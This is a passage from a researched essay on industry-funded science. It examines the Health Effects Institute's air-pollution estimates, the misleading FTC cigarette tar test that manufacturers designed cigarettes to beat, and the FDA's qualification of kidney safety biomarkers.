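A simplified case, with straight lines in place of the curves, shows how stopping too early can distort the estimate. Suppose pollution and season have a correlation of *ρ*, and in the first round the program attributes to pollution some deaths that are really due to the season. Each further round multiplies the error in the pollution estimate by *ρ*². If *ρ* is 0.95, *ρ*² is about 0.90, so each round removes only about a tenth of the remaining error. A program that stops when a round changes the estimate by 0.001 therefore leaves an error of about 0.009. This hardly matters if the true effect is 0.5, but if the true effect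 is 0.002, the program reports about 0.011, more than five times the true effect.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins, including members of the national study's team, and others at Health Canada identified problems with the method in 2002. *On the use of generalized additive models in time-series studies* (2002) reports that the software's default settings can mislead when the effects are small and the model contains at least two smooth curves. Studies of daily deaths and air pollution often meet both conditions. The software also understated the uncertainty of its estimates because it treated the curves as straight lines when it calculated the margin of error.

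The Johns Hopkins team reran the national study, first with a stricter setting and then with a different type of model that estimates all the parts together:

| Analysis | Increase in deaths for each extra 10 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre of air |
|---|---|
| Original software setting | 0.41% |
| Same model, stricter setting | 0.27% |
| Different model | 0.21% |

The last figure is about half the first. In a hypothetical city with 100 deaths on an ordinary day, a rise of 20 micrograms would be associated with 0.82 extra deaths under the original estimate and 0.42 under the last one. The differences between cities followed the same pattern as before.

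The mistake affected most studies of this type, regardless of who had paid for them. It did not affect the Six Cities and American Cancer Society results, which came from following individuals over many years and used another kind of model. The institute published the corrected figures in *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003), together with 21 short reports from other researchers and two commentaries by special panels of its review committee. The discovery delayed the EPA, which was finishing a review of the science on particles.

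This correction favoured the carmakers because it roughly halved an estimate of the harm from pollution, whereas the Six Cities reanalysis had favoured the EPA. An institute controlled by either sponsor would have had a reason to play down one of the two results, so together they are stronger evidence of independence than either is alone.

The review process did less well, since it had missed the error in the original estimate in 2000. Separate reviewers are a good defence against people who want a particular answer, but nobody wanted this error, and the reviewers came from a field in which most people used the same software and trusted its defaults. The institute's openness about methods and its readiness to replace a prominent result helped it afterwards. It has also encouraged researchers to post their data online, and Greenbaum gave the national study as an example in his testimony.

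### Too close to its sponsors, or too distant?

The sponsors have the most influence when the institute decides what to study. They can't choose the researchers, but they can press for one topic over another, and outsiders can't easily see which studies were left out of the plan. This would be agenda capture, which the separation of committees doesn't prevent.

Greenbaum answered that the sponsors offer advice alongside many other groups. The sponsors also want different things, which limits what any one of them can get. Some of their requests have led to unwelcome findings. At their urging, the institute selected three teams to study exposure to low levels of fine particles among 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans, and all three found that exposure was associated with harm to health. Greenbaum did not specify which sponsors had asked for this research. If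 the request came mainly from the EPA, it is little evidence of the carmakers' willingness to hear bad news.

Official reviewers in the institute's early years had the opposite worry, that it was too distant from its sponsors. GAO's audit, *Air Quality Standards* (1986), recommended a more open dialogue with the EPA, which rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current issues. In 1993 a National Academy of Sciences review found that the work was of high quality but not relevant or timely enough. As Keating recounts, the review advised the institute to improve relations with its sponsors, write a strategic plan, look for funders outside the car industry and worry less about keeping contributions equal. The institute then expanded its mission, board and sponsorship. Some of the sponsors' present influence over the agenda is thus a response to these early criticisms.

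Other critics object to partnering with industry at all. At the 2022 workshop, Gary Ruskin, who runs the campaign group US Right to Know, said that a body like the institute would be a "nonstarter" for food and chemicals. He said documents obtained by his group showed that Coca-Cola and other food companies promoted such partnerships to control the debate about public health. Lisa Bero, who studies research bias, argued that transparency does not guarantee independence, and that independent researchers and independent funders should control the work from start to finish.

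The institute meets only part of Bero's standard. Its sponsors have no say in selecting, supervising or reviewing studies, but they are not independent funders. Earlier in the same discussion, Greenbaum had said that public money for environmental health research had declined and that a mechanism like the institute at least avoids some of the worst effects of industry funding. This is a reasonable defence if the alternative is research that companies run themselves, but a weaker one if the government could afford to pay for all the research. Audits and peer review don't show that the institute's results are free of funding bias, since the Cochrane review of drug trials found bias that standard quality checks had missed. A more direct test would compare the institute's estimates with those of similar studies funded in other ways.

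Delay is another concern, because a company that expects a strict new rule benefits from every year the regulator waits for more evidence. In December 1986 GAO issued a separate report on how slowly the EPA updated its air quality standards. The agency should have finished reviewing them all by 1980 but had completed only one review by then. GAO found that the EPA sometimes caused delays by waiting for new research, which then required further rounds of review and comment. GAO was criticizing the EPA in general, but an institute whose studies last several years could easily make the problem worse. In the Six Cities dispute, the EPA set its limits in 1997 without waiting for the reanalysis, which came three years later. The software error did hold up a review, but the EPA could hardly have ignored it responsibly.

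Much of the praise for the institute comes from people connected to it. The most independent assessment of its early years is GAO's 1986 audit, which concluded that the research was of high quality and that funding should continue. But the audit's evidence on credibility consisted of the opinions of EPA and industry officials, and only four of the institute's 49 projects were complete. Keating worked for EPA, which describes him as the scientist who manages its relationship with the institute. Powers, one of the institute's founders, co-wrote the workshop report in which Keating's account appeared. The Six Cities reanalysis and the 2003 corrections are better grounds for trust than these opinions, because readers can see which sponsor each result hurt.

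### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The equal split between the EPA and the industry no longer shows up in the accounts. The Health Effects Institute gives these figures in its 2025 annual report, rounded here to the nearest $10,000:

| Source of income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the core air pollution programme | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
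| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
| Other non-federal grants and contracts | $0.87 million | $0.48 million |
| Other income | $0.14 million | $0.16 million |
| Total | $12.97 million | $13.25 million |

The EPA still supplied more than half of the total because its contracts for research on oil and gas development more than doubled. In the core programme, however, EPA grants fell from 82% to 42% of what the industry contributed. A single year's accounts may overstate the change, since a five-year EPA grant was ending. The institute spent more than it received in both years, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million in mid-2023 to $5.9 million two years later.

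A new EPA grant that began in September 2025 is worth $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a database of government awards, which lists "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the grant's goals. The grant that ran from 2015 to 2020 was worth $25 million, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*. The yearly average has therefore dropped from $5 million to $3 million, which is what the EPA paid in the institute's early days, before decades of inflation. If industry contributions stay at about $5.25 million a year, the EPA will provide only 36% of the two sides' combined funding for the core programme. The EPA will still have a say in who sits on the board, but the institute will depend more on the companies.

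The institute has fared better than many university researchers. SEJ's *EPA Research Cuts Stoke Fears Over Scientific Independence* reports that in spring 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many EPA research grants partway through, including one for a study of how heat and air pollution together affect children in New York. In November 2026 the Health Effects Institute was still inviting applications for research funding, including for a three-year award for early-career scientists.

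It is less clear how much the EPA will use the results. In January 2026 the agency decided to stop calculating the monetary value of health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). Those calculations relied on estimates of avoided deaths from studies like Six Cities. The institute's rules protect its findings from the sponsors until publication, but give it no control over how a regulator uses them afterwards.

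## Cigarette tar testing: an official method that understated exposure

The Health Effects Institute keeps its sponsors away from the measuring, whereas the method for testing American cigarettes came from the industry. For 42 years the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, accepted tar and nicotine figures from a smoking machine whose settings tobacco researchers had picked in the 1930s. The average tar reading fell by 44% between 1968 and 1997, but smokers kept inhaling nearly as much tar as before. The National Cancer Institute, meanwhile, had invited company scientists to help it develop a less dangerous cigarette.

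### What the smoking machine did

The machine drew a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. A filter pad caught the smoke particles, and the laboratory worked out the tar and nicotine from what the pad had collected.

These settings come from a 1936 paper by industry researchers who wanted to compare the cigarettes of the day. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), usually known as Monograph 13, calls the choice of settings arbitrary. The choice probably mattered little then, because nearly all cigarettes were unfiltered and about the same length, weight and thickness.

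In March 1966 the FTC told manufacturers they could generally advertise tar and nicotine figures from this test, the Cambridge Filter Method, if they made no claims about reducing health hazards. It published the method in 1967, and the International Organization for Standardization later adopted it, according to *A proposed cigarette emissions topography protocol reflecting smokers' natural environment use behavior*. Canada, Australia and Britain used much the same procedure.

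The FTC intended the machine test to give smokers a uniform way to compare brands, not to imitate how a person smokes. It explained in the Federal Register (2008) that no test known in 1966 could imitate human smoking.

### A repeatable reading that did not track intake

A measurement is repeatable if the same procedure gives nearly the same number each time, and valid if it measures what people use it to judge. Smokers wanted to know how much tar and nicotine they would inhale, or at least which of two brands would give them less. A machine that puffs every brand identically can show this only if people also smoke every brand the same way. But most smokers are addicted to nicotine, and puff harder or more often on a weak cigarette to get their usual dose. An AI test that allows one attempt and no tools can likewise fail to reflect how people use the system.

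A study of 2,031 adult smokers in England, published in 2001, shows how far apart the two numbers could be. Jarvis and colleagues measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in the smokers' saliva. Its level stays fairly steady through the day because its half-life is about 16 hours. In a typical smoker, 300 nanograms per millilitre of blood corresponds to about 24 milligrams of nicotine a day, which is 1.2 milligrams a cigarette for someone who smokes 20. Using this kind of conversion, the researchers estimated how much nicotine smokers took in from brands with different machine readings:

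| Brands, by machine reading for nicotine | Average machine reading per cigarette | Estimated human intake per cigarette | Intake divided by reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 mg | 0.14 mg | 1.17 mg | 8.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.75 mg | 0.57 mg | 1.22 mg | 2.1 |
| Above 0.75 mg | 0.91 mg | 1.31 mg | 1.4 |

The average machine reading for the strongest brands was 6.5 times that for the weakest, but smokers of the strongest took in only 12% more nicotine per cigarette. After the researchers controlled for other differences, the machine reading explained less than 1% of the variation in cotinine.

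These smokers had chosen their own brands, and the low-yield group included more occasional smokers, so the comparison is not perfectly fair. Other researchers have asked people to switch brands and measured them before and after. They express the result as a degree of compensation, *C*. If a smoker's machine yield changes from *Y*₁ to *Y*₂ and actual intake changes from *I*₁ to *I*₂, then

*I*₂ / *I*₁ = (*Y*₂ / *Y*₁)^(1 − *C*).

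Intake falls in proportion to the machine reading when *C* is 0 and does not fall at all when *C* is 1. In the larger experiments that lasted more than a month, *C* was about 0.8. At that value, a smoker who moved to a brand with half the machine yield would take in 0.5^0.2, or 87%, as much nicotine, a cut of 13% rather than the 50% the label implies. Shorter experiments gave values from 0.2 to 1. The National Cancer Institute concluded that compensation appears to be complete in people who switch of their own accord.

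The amount of tar a smoker gets per milligram of nicotine also depends on how they smoke. Machine readings suggested that this ratio was lower for low-yield cigarettes, which might still have made them safer if the same were true for smokers. But in a 1994 test by R. J. Reynolds, the ratio for the Now brand rose from 8.3 with the standard puffs to 11.0 when the machine took 50-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds.

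### Cigarettes designed for the machine

Manufacturers' most important change was to put tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. Among 32 American brands, air made up 0% to 83% of a standard puff. The tobacco itself was not much weaker. Cigarettes with a nicotine reading of 0.1 milligrams contained 8.7 to 11.2 milligrams before they were lit, close to the American average of 10.2.

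If a share *d* of each puff is air, a smoker needs a puff of 35 / (1 − *d*) millilitres to get as much smoke as from an undiluted 35-millilitre puff. Puffs from Marlboro Lights were 23% air, so a smoker needed 45 millilitres, only slightly more than the 43-millilitre average across 32 studies. People also puffed more often than the machine, pausing for 34 seconds between puffs instead of 58. Puffs from Carlton 100s were 83% air, so a smoker would have needed an impractical 206 millilitres.

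Smokers of such heavily diluted brands could also cover the holes. These were usually 11 to 15 millimetres from the mouth end, where lips and fingers could easily block them but the machine left them open. When researchers taped over half the holes on a cigarette rated at about 4 milligrams of tar, the machine reading rose from 4.4 to 7.0 milligrams. With all the holes covered, it reached 12.6.

Scientists disagree about how often smokers cover the ventilation holes in cigarette filters. Independent researchers who examined tar stains found signs of it on 58% of 135 discarded filters from ultra-light brands. Industry scientists consider the stain method unreliable. They look for traces of saliva instead, and put the figure at 15% for 900 British filters, but their method misses holes covered by fingers. Averages across brands can also hide higher rates for the weakest cigarettes. A British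 American Tobacco study in Switzerland found lip marks beyond the holes in 43% of cases for a 1-milligram brand, against 22% for a full-strength one. The industry scientists' position has some support for ordinary light cigarettes. In two experiments, covering the holes on Marlboro Lights made no difference to the carbon monoxide that smokers absorbed.

Other design changes took advantage of the machine's timing and its stopping point. The machine puffed once a minute, so it took fewer puffs from a faster-burning cigarette. Between 1969 and 1974, the number of machine puffs per cigarette fell from 9.8 to 8.8 for 12 best-selling Canadian brands, and their tar readings fell from 22 to 19 milligrams. On filter cigarettes, the machine stopped 3 millimetres short of the paper wrapped around the filter. A longer wrapper made it stop earlier, but a smoker could still burn the tobacco under the wrapper.

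Company documents show that much of this was deliberate. In a 1961 memo, Philip Morris anticipated that smokers would try to maintain their nicotine intake. In 1975 the company found that people smoking Marlboro Lights took in as much smoke as those smoking regular Marlboros. In a 1977 document, British American Tobacco asked whether it should "cheat" the official league tables with cigarettes that would rank low for tar but deliver more to smokers. A 1984 company paper recommended developing designs that would let smokers get much more out of a cigarette, "irrespective of the ethics involved".

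D. E. Creighton, a scientist at British American Tobacco, described one such design to the company's marketers. A cigarette with a new filter gave about 1 milligram of tar on the machine, but consumers found it too strong. Creighton's team tested these filters with 35- and 50-millilitre puffs, looking for designs whose delivery rose proportionally more than the puff volume. The company had a more informative test than the government's and used it to find cigarettes on which the official test would be most wrong. Manufacturers could do this because the FTC protocol was public and never varied, whereas some AI tests use data that developers never see.

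Brown & Williamson's Barclay cigarette had plastic channels that carried air through the filter to the mouth end, where a smoker's lips could block or crush them. The machine rated it at 1 milligram of tar, but competitors complained to the FTC that smokers got much more. In 1985 the courts ruled that the test could not give proper figures for this type of filter. Barclay's rivals quickly reported a trick that only one company was using, but they had no such reason to complain about ordinary filter holes, which also helped their own brands.

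### The Tobacco Working Group

The machine test gave companies a tar reading to lower. The National Cancer Institute had the more ambitious aim of finding a less harmful cigarette. It set up a Less Hazardous Cigarette Working Group in 1968, according to a National Academies timeline. This became the Tobacco Working Group, in which company scientists helped government scientists plan the research.

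According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a history of dental research that compares the sugar and tobacco industries, the institute invited the companies because they knew the product better than the government did and only they could put a new cigarette on the market. The institute also assumed that they wanted to sell safer cigarettes and would cooperate if it approached them positively.

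This overlooked the companies' legal and commercial position. They publicly denied that smoking caused any disease, so they could not advertise a safer cigarette without admitting that their existing ones were dangerous. Their internal documents describe filters that removed particular poisons from smoke, and catalysts such as palladium that reduced cancer-causing substances. According to the National Cancer Institute, no manufacturer developed these ideas into a product with a scientifically established benefit to smokers.

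In September 1968, the year the group began, participants at a tobacco research conference in Hilton Head, South Carolina, discussed two possible kinds of cigarette: one that would reassure smokers about their health and one that would actually cause less disease. The industry mostly pursued the reassuring kind. The government's search for a better cigarette made those cigarettes easier to sell by supporting the idea that smokers worried about cancer could switch brands instead of quitting. Taking part in the group also gave the companies a say in federal research plans.

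They had information that could have changed those plans. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that cigarette companies had not told regulators or the public health community all they knew about compensation, the tendency of smokers given weaker cigarettes to puff harder. A group trying to reduce what smokers inhaled needed to know about this, because otherwise it could mistake a low machine reading for progress. Kessler's finding covers the industry's conduct in general and does not prove that any particular scientist hid results from the working group.

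The companies may not have needed to take control of the agenda, since the institute had already chosen a goal that suited them. Researchers can do sound work on filters and tobacco blends for years without asking whether the promise of a safer cigarette will keep people smoking. Monograph 13 later found that many smokers chose low-yield brands instead of quitting, even though quitting would have reduced their risk.

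The group's end is less well documented than its beginning. SourceWatch's *NCI Tobacco Working Group*, a wiki entry, reports that dissatisfaction with the group led to an oversight committee being created in 1973. It also reports that the group eventually disbanded and that its chairman, Gio Gori, had to retire and went to work for the tobacco industry. This account needs some caution because SourceWatch campaigns against corporate influence and is hostile to the industry.

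Gori continued to support low-yield cigarettes as the evidence against smoking mounted. In September 1978 he and Cornelius Lynch published "Toward Less Hazardous Cigarettes" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce included the article in the record of a hearing that year. But his later research with Lynch helped discredit the machine readings. In 1985 they reported only a weak correlation, 0.23, between a brand's official nicotine yield and blood cotinine in 865 smokers recruited in shopping malls. In an earlier study of two brands rated at 1 milligram of tar, smokers of one had an average cotinine level of 322 nanograms per millilitre, slightly above the typical 300. Smokers of the other averaged 195, so some very weak cigarettes did lower intake, though by much less than the machine readings implied.

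Canada tried a similar partnership in the 1990s. Three of the ten members of its 1996 expert committee on cigarette modification came from tobacco companies, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*. The Canadian reports printed the industry members' dissenting opinions directly beneath the majority's conclusions, and some of those opinions challenged widely accepted facts. The Health Effects Institute also prints disagreements next to findings, but they come from reviewers who do not work for a sponsor.

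### What officials had reason to believe

In the 1960s, changing the cigarette seemed a reasonable way to help people who could not stop smoking, though it is easy to make the officials of that time look foolish or corrupt. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* argues that people at the time had "earnest hopes" of reducing the risks of cigarettes. The Surgeon General's 1964 report found that pipe and cigar smokers had a much lower risk of lung cancer than cigarette smokers, and the president of the American Medical Association was among those who suggested switching.

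The case for less tar was also reasonable. Scientists had given mice cancer by painting tar on their backs, and in 1966 the US Public Health Service judged that most of the evidence suggested that lower-tar smoke was less harmful. Studies of several populations in the late 1960s and 1970s then found less lung cancer among smokers of filtered or lower-tar brands.

National lung cancer death rates kept rising as low-yield cigarettes took over the market, and among white men they did not peak until 1990. The American Cancer Society ran two very large studies of smokers more than 20 years apart. Participants in the later study smoked cigarettes with much lower tar readings, but their risk of lung cancer was higher, even after researchers adjusted for how many cigarettes they smoked and for how long.

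The National Cancer Institute offers two explanations for the earlier, more hopeful findings. First, people who choose low-tar brands tend to worry about their health, and they may later quit or cut down in greater numbers. If researchers record only the brand someone smoked at the start, they attribute the benefit of quitting to the brand. Second, many studies compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day. Some people smoked more after switching to a weaker brand, and this comparison leaves out the harm from the extra cigarettes.

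Good faith therefore explains why the FTC adopted the test, but it is a weaker defence of keeping it for so long. In 1974 a Philip Morris researcher, R. Fagan, argued that the company need not tell the FTC that some smokers got more tar than the rating, because published papers already showed that puffing patterns changed the yield. Fagan was right about the papers, but the FTC could learn from them that smokers vary without learning that companies were designing products around that variation. Commissioner Jon Leibowitz said in 2008 that tobacco companies had never given the FTC their research showing that lower ratings did not reduce intake. The government had less excuse from 1983, when Neal Benowitz and colleagues published "Smokers of low-yield cigarettes do not consume less nicotine" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

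### Why the guidance lasted until 2008

Testing moved to an industry laboratory in 1987, which created an apparent conflict of interest. The average tar reading, weighted by sales, fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 13.3 in 1987 and 12.0 in 1997, so more than four-fifths of the decline had occurred by the year of the move. A government laboratory that followed the same protocol would have got the same misleading readings.

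In 1994 the FTC and Congressman Henry Waxman asked the National Cancer Institute to hold a conference on the test. The FTC proposed changes in 1997. Cigarette companies wanted to keep the existing method, while public health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader scientific review. The FTC requested that review in 1998, and it led to Monograph 13 three years later. The institute had once looked for a less hazardous cigarette with the companies' help, but it now concluded that 50 years of design changes had brought no benefit to public health.

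The FTC took another seven years to act. It admitted that it lacked the scientific expertise to design a new test, and it had long recommended that Congress give the job to a health agency. Meanwhile, the government's name gave the figures authority. Advertisements described the ratings as results "by FTC Method", even though an FTC consumer alert warned people not to trust them. The FTC had not required companies to disclose the yields; the manufacturers had agreed among themselves in 1970 to print them in advertisements. Nor had the FTC ever defined or authorised terms such as "light". Yet in 2008 Philip Morris told the Supreme Court that the FTC had required the disclosures.

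When the FTC proposed withdrawing its guidance in July 2008, 27 of the 36 comments it received supported the plan and seven opposed it. The opponents included all four major American cigarette manufacturers. They argued that consumers needed a single standard, and Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby" in which each company would pick its own method. A common standard is meant to prevent this, but the FTC replied that the figures were "confusing at best" and that nobody could say when a better test would be ready. The withdrawal took effect on 26 November 2008. Companies could still publish machine readings that did not mislead people, but could no longer imply that the FTC endorsed them.

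Later protocols fix some of the old test's faults. One, described in *The influencing factors of health hazards of benzo[a]pyrene in cigarette mainstream smoke*, takes 55-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds with all the filter holes covered, so a manufacturer can't lower the reading by adding holes. But *A Comparison between Cigarette Topography from a One-Week Natural Environment Study* notes that none of the commonly used protocols has been shown to represent realistic puffing, and manufacturers can design cigarettes to score well on any fixed set of puffs. Measuring cotinine in volunteers avoids this problem for nicotine, because the result reflects how they actually smoked. It is slower and more expensive than machine testing, though, and it still can't show whether a new design will cause less cancer decades later.

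## Kidney safety markers: drug companies pool data for regulators

Cotinine, which showed how much nicotine smokers were actually taking in, is a biomarker, a substance in the body whose level indicates something harder to observe. Drug companies want biomarkers of organ damage because they need to know whether a new compound harms the kidneys before many people take it. A pathologist can examine a rat's kidney under a microscope, but in human trials doctors mostly have to rely on blood and urine tests. For decades they measured two waste products that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, creatinine and urea (reported as blood urea nitrogen, or BUN). Both tests often miss early damage and give little indication of which part of the kidney is injured.

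Several companies had developed better tests in-house. These were of limited use to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, because nobody had independently validated them, according to Pharmafile's *Companies share secrets to reduce unforeseen phase I problems*. To address this, the FDA and the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit in Tucson, Arizona, announced the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium on 16 March 2006. Five large drug companies would share their laboratory methods for predicting whether a compound was safe. Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006) notes that the FDA would advise the consortium without being a member.

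C-Path was only a year old. It grew out of the Critical Path Initiative, which the FDA had launched in 2004. Woodcock and Woosley (2008) write that the public expected more of drugs at the time, while the industry's productivity was falling. Janet Woodcock was a senior FDA official and Raymond Woosley ran C-Path. By mid-2008 the consortium had scientists from 16 companies, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*.

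### Testing the markers in rats

The consortium considered 22 possible markers of kidney damage and put forward seven, because many of the others had too little evidence. All seven are measurements of protein in urine. One measures kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1), which is scarce in a healthy kidney. Injured kidney cells make a lot of it, and part of the molecule breaks off into the urine.

In *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (2009), FDA reviewers Blank, De Felice and colleagues describe how the companies tested the markers. Researchers gave rats different doses of a compound known to damage kidneys, such as the cancer drug cisplatin or the antibiotic gentamicin. Other rats got no drug, or a compound not expected to harm the kidneys. Most studies lasted one to three weeks. The researchers collected urine and blood, killed the rats and sliced one kidney, and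 a pathologist graded the damage in the slice from 0 (none) to 5 (extensive). That grade was the standard for judging the markers, so a good marker would be high in rats with visible damage and low in the rest.

Merck tested 11 kidney poisons, Novartis eight and the FDA's laboratory four. The only poisons all three tested were cisplatin and gentamicin, and the only new marker all three measured was KIM-1. Their cut-offs for KIM-1 were nearly the same. The cut-off that kept false alarms to 5% of undamaged rats was 1.87 times the normal level in the Novartis data, 1.88 times in Merck's and 1.77 times in the FDA's. This is encouraging, though Merck and Novartis never measured portions of the same urine samples, which would have checked more directly whether their laboratories agreed.

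### Area under the curve, with seven invented rats

Raising a marker's cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more injuries. To compare markers without choosing a cut-off, the consortium plotted the share of injured rats each marker caught against the share of uninjured rats it wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under that curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect marker and 0.5 for a useless one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen injured rat has a higher reading than a randomly chosen uninjured one.

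The readings below are invented and show multiples of the normal level.

| Rat | Received the poison | Damage under the microscope | KIM-1 | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| B | Yes | Yes | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| C | Yes | Yes | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| D | No | No | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| E | No | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| F | No | No | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| G | Yes | No | 3.0 | 1.1 |

Pairing each of the three injured rats with each of the four uninjured rats gives 12 pairs. On KIM-1, the injured rat has the higher reading in 11 of them (the exception is A paired with G), so the AUC is 11/12, or 0.92. On creatinine, A has a higher reading than only D, while B and C have higher readings than all four uninjured rats. The injured rat is therefore higher in nine of the 12 pairs, an AUC of 0.75.

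The European Medicines Agency's *Final Conclusions on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2009) gives the figures for the Novartis studies. In 135 rats with damaged tubules (the fine tubes that recover useful substances from filtered fluid) and about 600 without, KIM-1 had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.75 for BUN and 0.72 for creatinine.

### Disputes over excluded rats and unblinded slides

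Rat G received the poison and its KIM-1 tripled, but the pathologist saw no damage. The consortium preferred to leave such rats out, arguing that KIM-1 might rise before damage becomes visible, or because of damage in a part of the kidney outside the slice. Both are possible, but excluding Rat G helps KIM-1 more than creatinine. It raises KIM-1's AUC from 0.92 to a perfect 1.00, and creatinine's only from 0.75 to 0.78.

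The choice also affected the results in real data. In Merck's cisplatin and gentamicin studies, creatinine (0.964) scored slightly better than albumin (0.944), one of the seven proposed markers, when the analysis included every rat. Without the awkward rats, albumin (0.987) overtook creatinine (0.950). These gaps are small compared with the margins of error, but the companies' preferred method did favour the markers they had proposed. The FDA team replied that nobody had shown that a raised marker predicted later damage. It based its conclusions on all the rats and counted cases like G as false positives.

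The reviewers also objected that the pathologists had known which rats got the poison. This is normal in drug safety studies, where knowing the dose helps a pathologist spot subtle harm, but in a test of a marker it can inflate the marker's apparent accuracy. The FDA suggested that Merck and Novartis swap slides, but the consortium sent 256 slides to an outside pathologist at SRI International, a research institute. The FDA had asked for the slides to be relabelled in random order, but Novartis didn't reorder its slides and Merck only partly shuffled its own, so the pathologist could still have guessed some of the doses.

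The outside pathologist and Novartis disagreed in 42% of cases on whether a rat was injured. The pathologist found at least slight damage in 53 of the 57 rats that Novartis had graded as normal. With the new grades, KIM-1's AUC in these studies fell from 0.95 to 0.82, and creatinine's fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Both sets of figures use the companies' exclusion method, because Novartis did not supply the other version. KIM-1 still clearly outperformed creatinine, but its lead shrank by about a third.

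### What the regulators accepted in 2008

The consortium filed its data with American and European regulators in June 2007 and had sent eight supplements by November, many in response to their requests. The FDA asked, for instance, whether the new markers beat the blood tests only in badly damaged kidneys, where detection is easy. The companies reran the analysis on milder cases, and KIM-1 still beat the blood tests. In May 2008 the two agencies finished their first joint qualification of biomarkers, as PharmaTimes' *EMEA, FDA jointly qualify renal biomarkers* (2008) reported. Qualification is a regulator's formal acceptance of a measurement for a stated context of use, meaning the particular decision the measurement may inform.

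For all seven markers, that context was detecting sudden drug-induced kidney damage in rats. Companies could use the markers voluntarily, alongside the two blood tests and examination of kidney tissue under a microscope. The FDA linked KIM-1, albumin, clusterin and trefoil factor-3 to damage in the tubules, and total protein, cystatin C and β2-microglobulin mainly to damage in the kidney's filters. Trefoil factor-3 had not outperformed either blood test, and the consortium claimed only that it added information.

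Stating the context guards against the mistake people made with the cigarette machine, whose readings were repeatable but not valid for choosing a safer brand. The regulators refused to qualify the markers for general monitoring of patients or volunteers, and the FDA ruled out using them as the main signal to stop giving someone a drug. A doctor tracking a patient's readings from day to day needs to know how the markers rise and fall as an injury develops and heals, and the rat data did not show this well enough. The agencies were willing to consider use in human trials case by case, partly to gather the missing evidence.

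In one of the FDA's own experiments, researchers gave rats increasing doses of mercury. KIM-1 at first rose faster than creatinine, but at the highest dose, where damage reached the maximum grade, it fell below creatinine. The experiment had only three rats per group, and the reviewers could not tell whether dying cells had stopped making the protein or the mercury had interfered with the measurement. Either way, a doctor relying on KIM-1 alone could have underestimated the worst injury.

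### From rats to people

The FDA took another decade to accept markers for use in humans. In *Clinical Review of PSTC/FNIH Kidney Safety Biomarker Qualification Submission*, FDA reviewers Blank and Thompson (2016) examined data from healthy volunteers filed by the consortium and the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. The full package followed in January 2018, and in July the agency accepted a panel of six urine markers in its *Biomarker Qualification Determination* (2018). Three of the six, KIM-1, clusterin and cystatin C, had also been on the rat list.

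The context of use was again narrow. Companies may use the panel alongside the traditional tests in first-stage trials on healthy volunteers if they already have reason to think a drug could injure the tubules. The panel combines its six markers into one number, a geometric mean, which is calculated by multiplying the six fold changes together and taking the sixth root. If a drug leaves two markers unchanged and raises the others by 20%, 30%, 50% and 100%, the combined measure rises by 29%. According to C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, the FDA accepted this number for groups of volunteers on the same dose, but not for monitoring one person. Group averages are steadier than one volunteer's readings, which can change for reasons unrelated to the drug.

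A newer panel of eight markers may go further. The consortium and its partner filed a plan for it in September 2022, and the FDA accepted the plan in December 2024. In its *Qualification Plan Determination Letter* (2024), the agency recommended a context of use that covers adults in early trials with reasonably good kidney function, not only healthy volunteers. C-Path still lists the full evidence package as the next step. Researchers are also collecting more of the kind of data that regulators found lacking in 2008. For *Early and Sensitive Detection of Cisplatin-Induced Kidney Injury Using Novel Biomarkers* (2025), Strader, Friedman and colleagues took samples from 105 cancer patients before a dose of cisplatin and seven times over the next three weeks.

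The consortium has also worked on other organs. In November 2025 the FDA qualified the consortium's liver marker, an enzyme called GLDH, for trial participants with muscle disease or injury. The standard liver tests measure enzymes that muscle also contains, so muscle damage can be mistaken for liver damage. GLDH comes mostly from the liver. Jiri Aubrecht, one of the lead researchers, said the decision came more than ten years after the first study (C-Path, 2025).

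### Why rivals had reason to cooperate

Once the FDA qualifies a marker, any company can use it for the stated purpose without the FDA reviewing the evidence again. That includes companies that contributed nothing, so no single firm has much reason to pay for the work. AgencyIQ's *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* calls this "a market failure of sorts". By pooling data, the members split the cost and produced evidence from several laboratories, which the regulators wanted anyway.

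Accurate markers also save companies money. A company that learns early that a compound damages kidneys can lower the dose or drop the compound before paying for large trials, while a false alarm can make it abandon a good drug. Companies therefore have a reason to want markers that neither miss damage nor raise false alarms. In 2008 Woodcock also hoped that if doctors could catch kidney damage early enough to stop treatment, the FDA might approve powerful drugs that it would otherwise have to reject.

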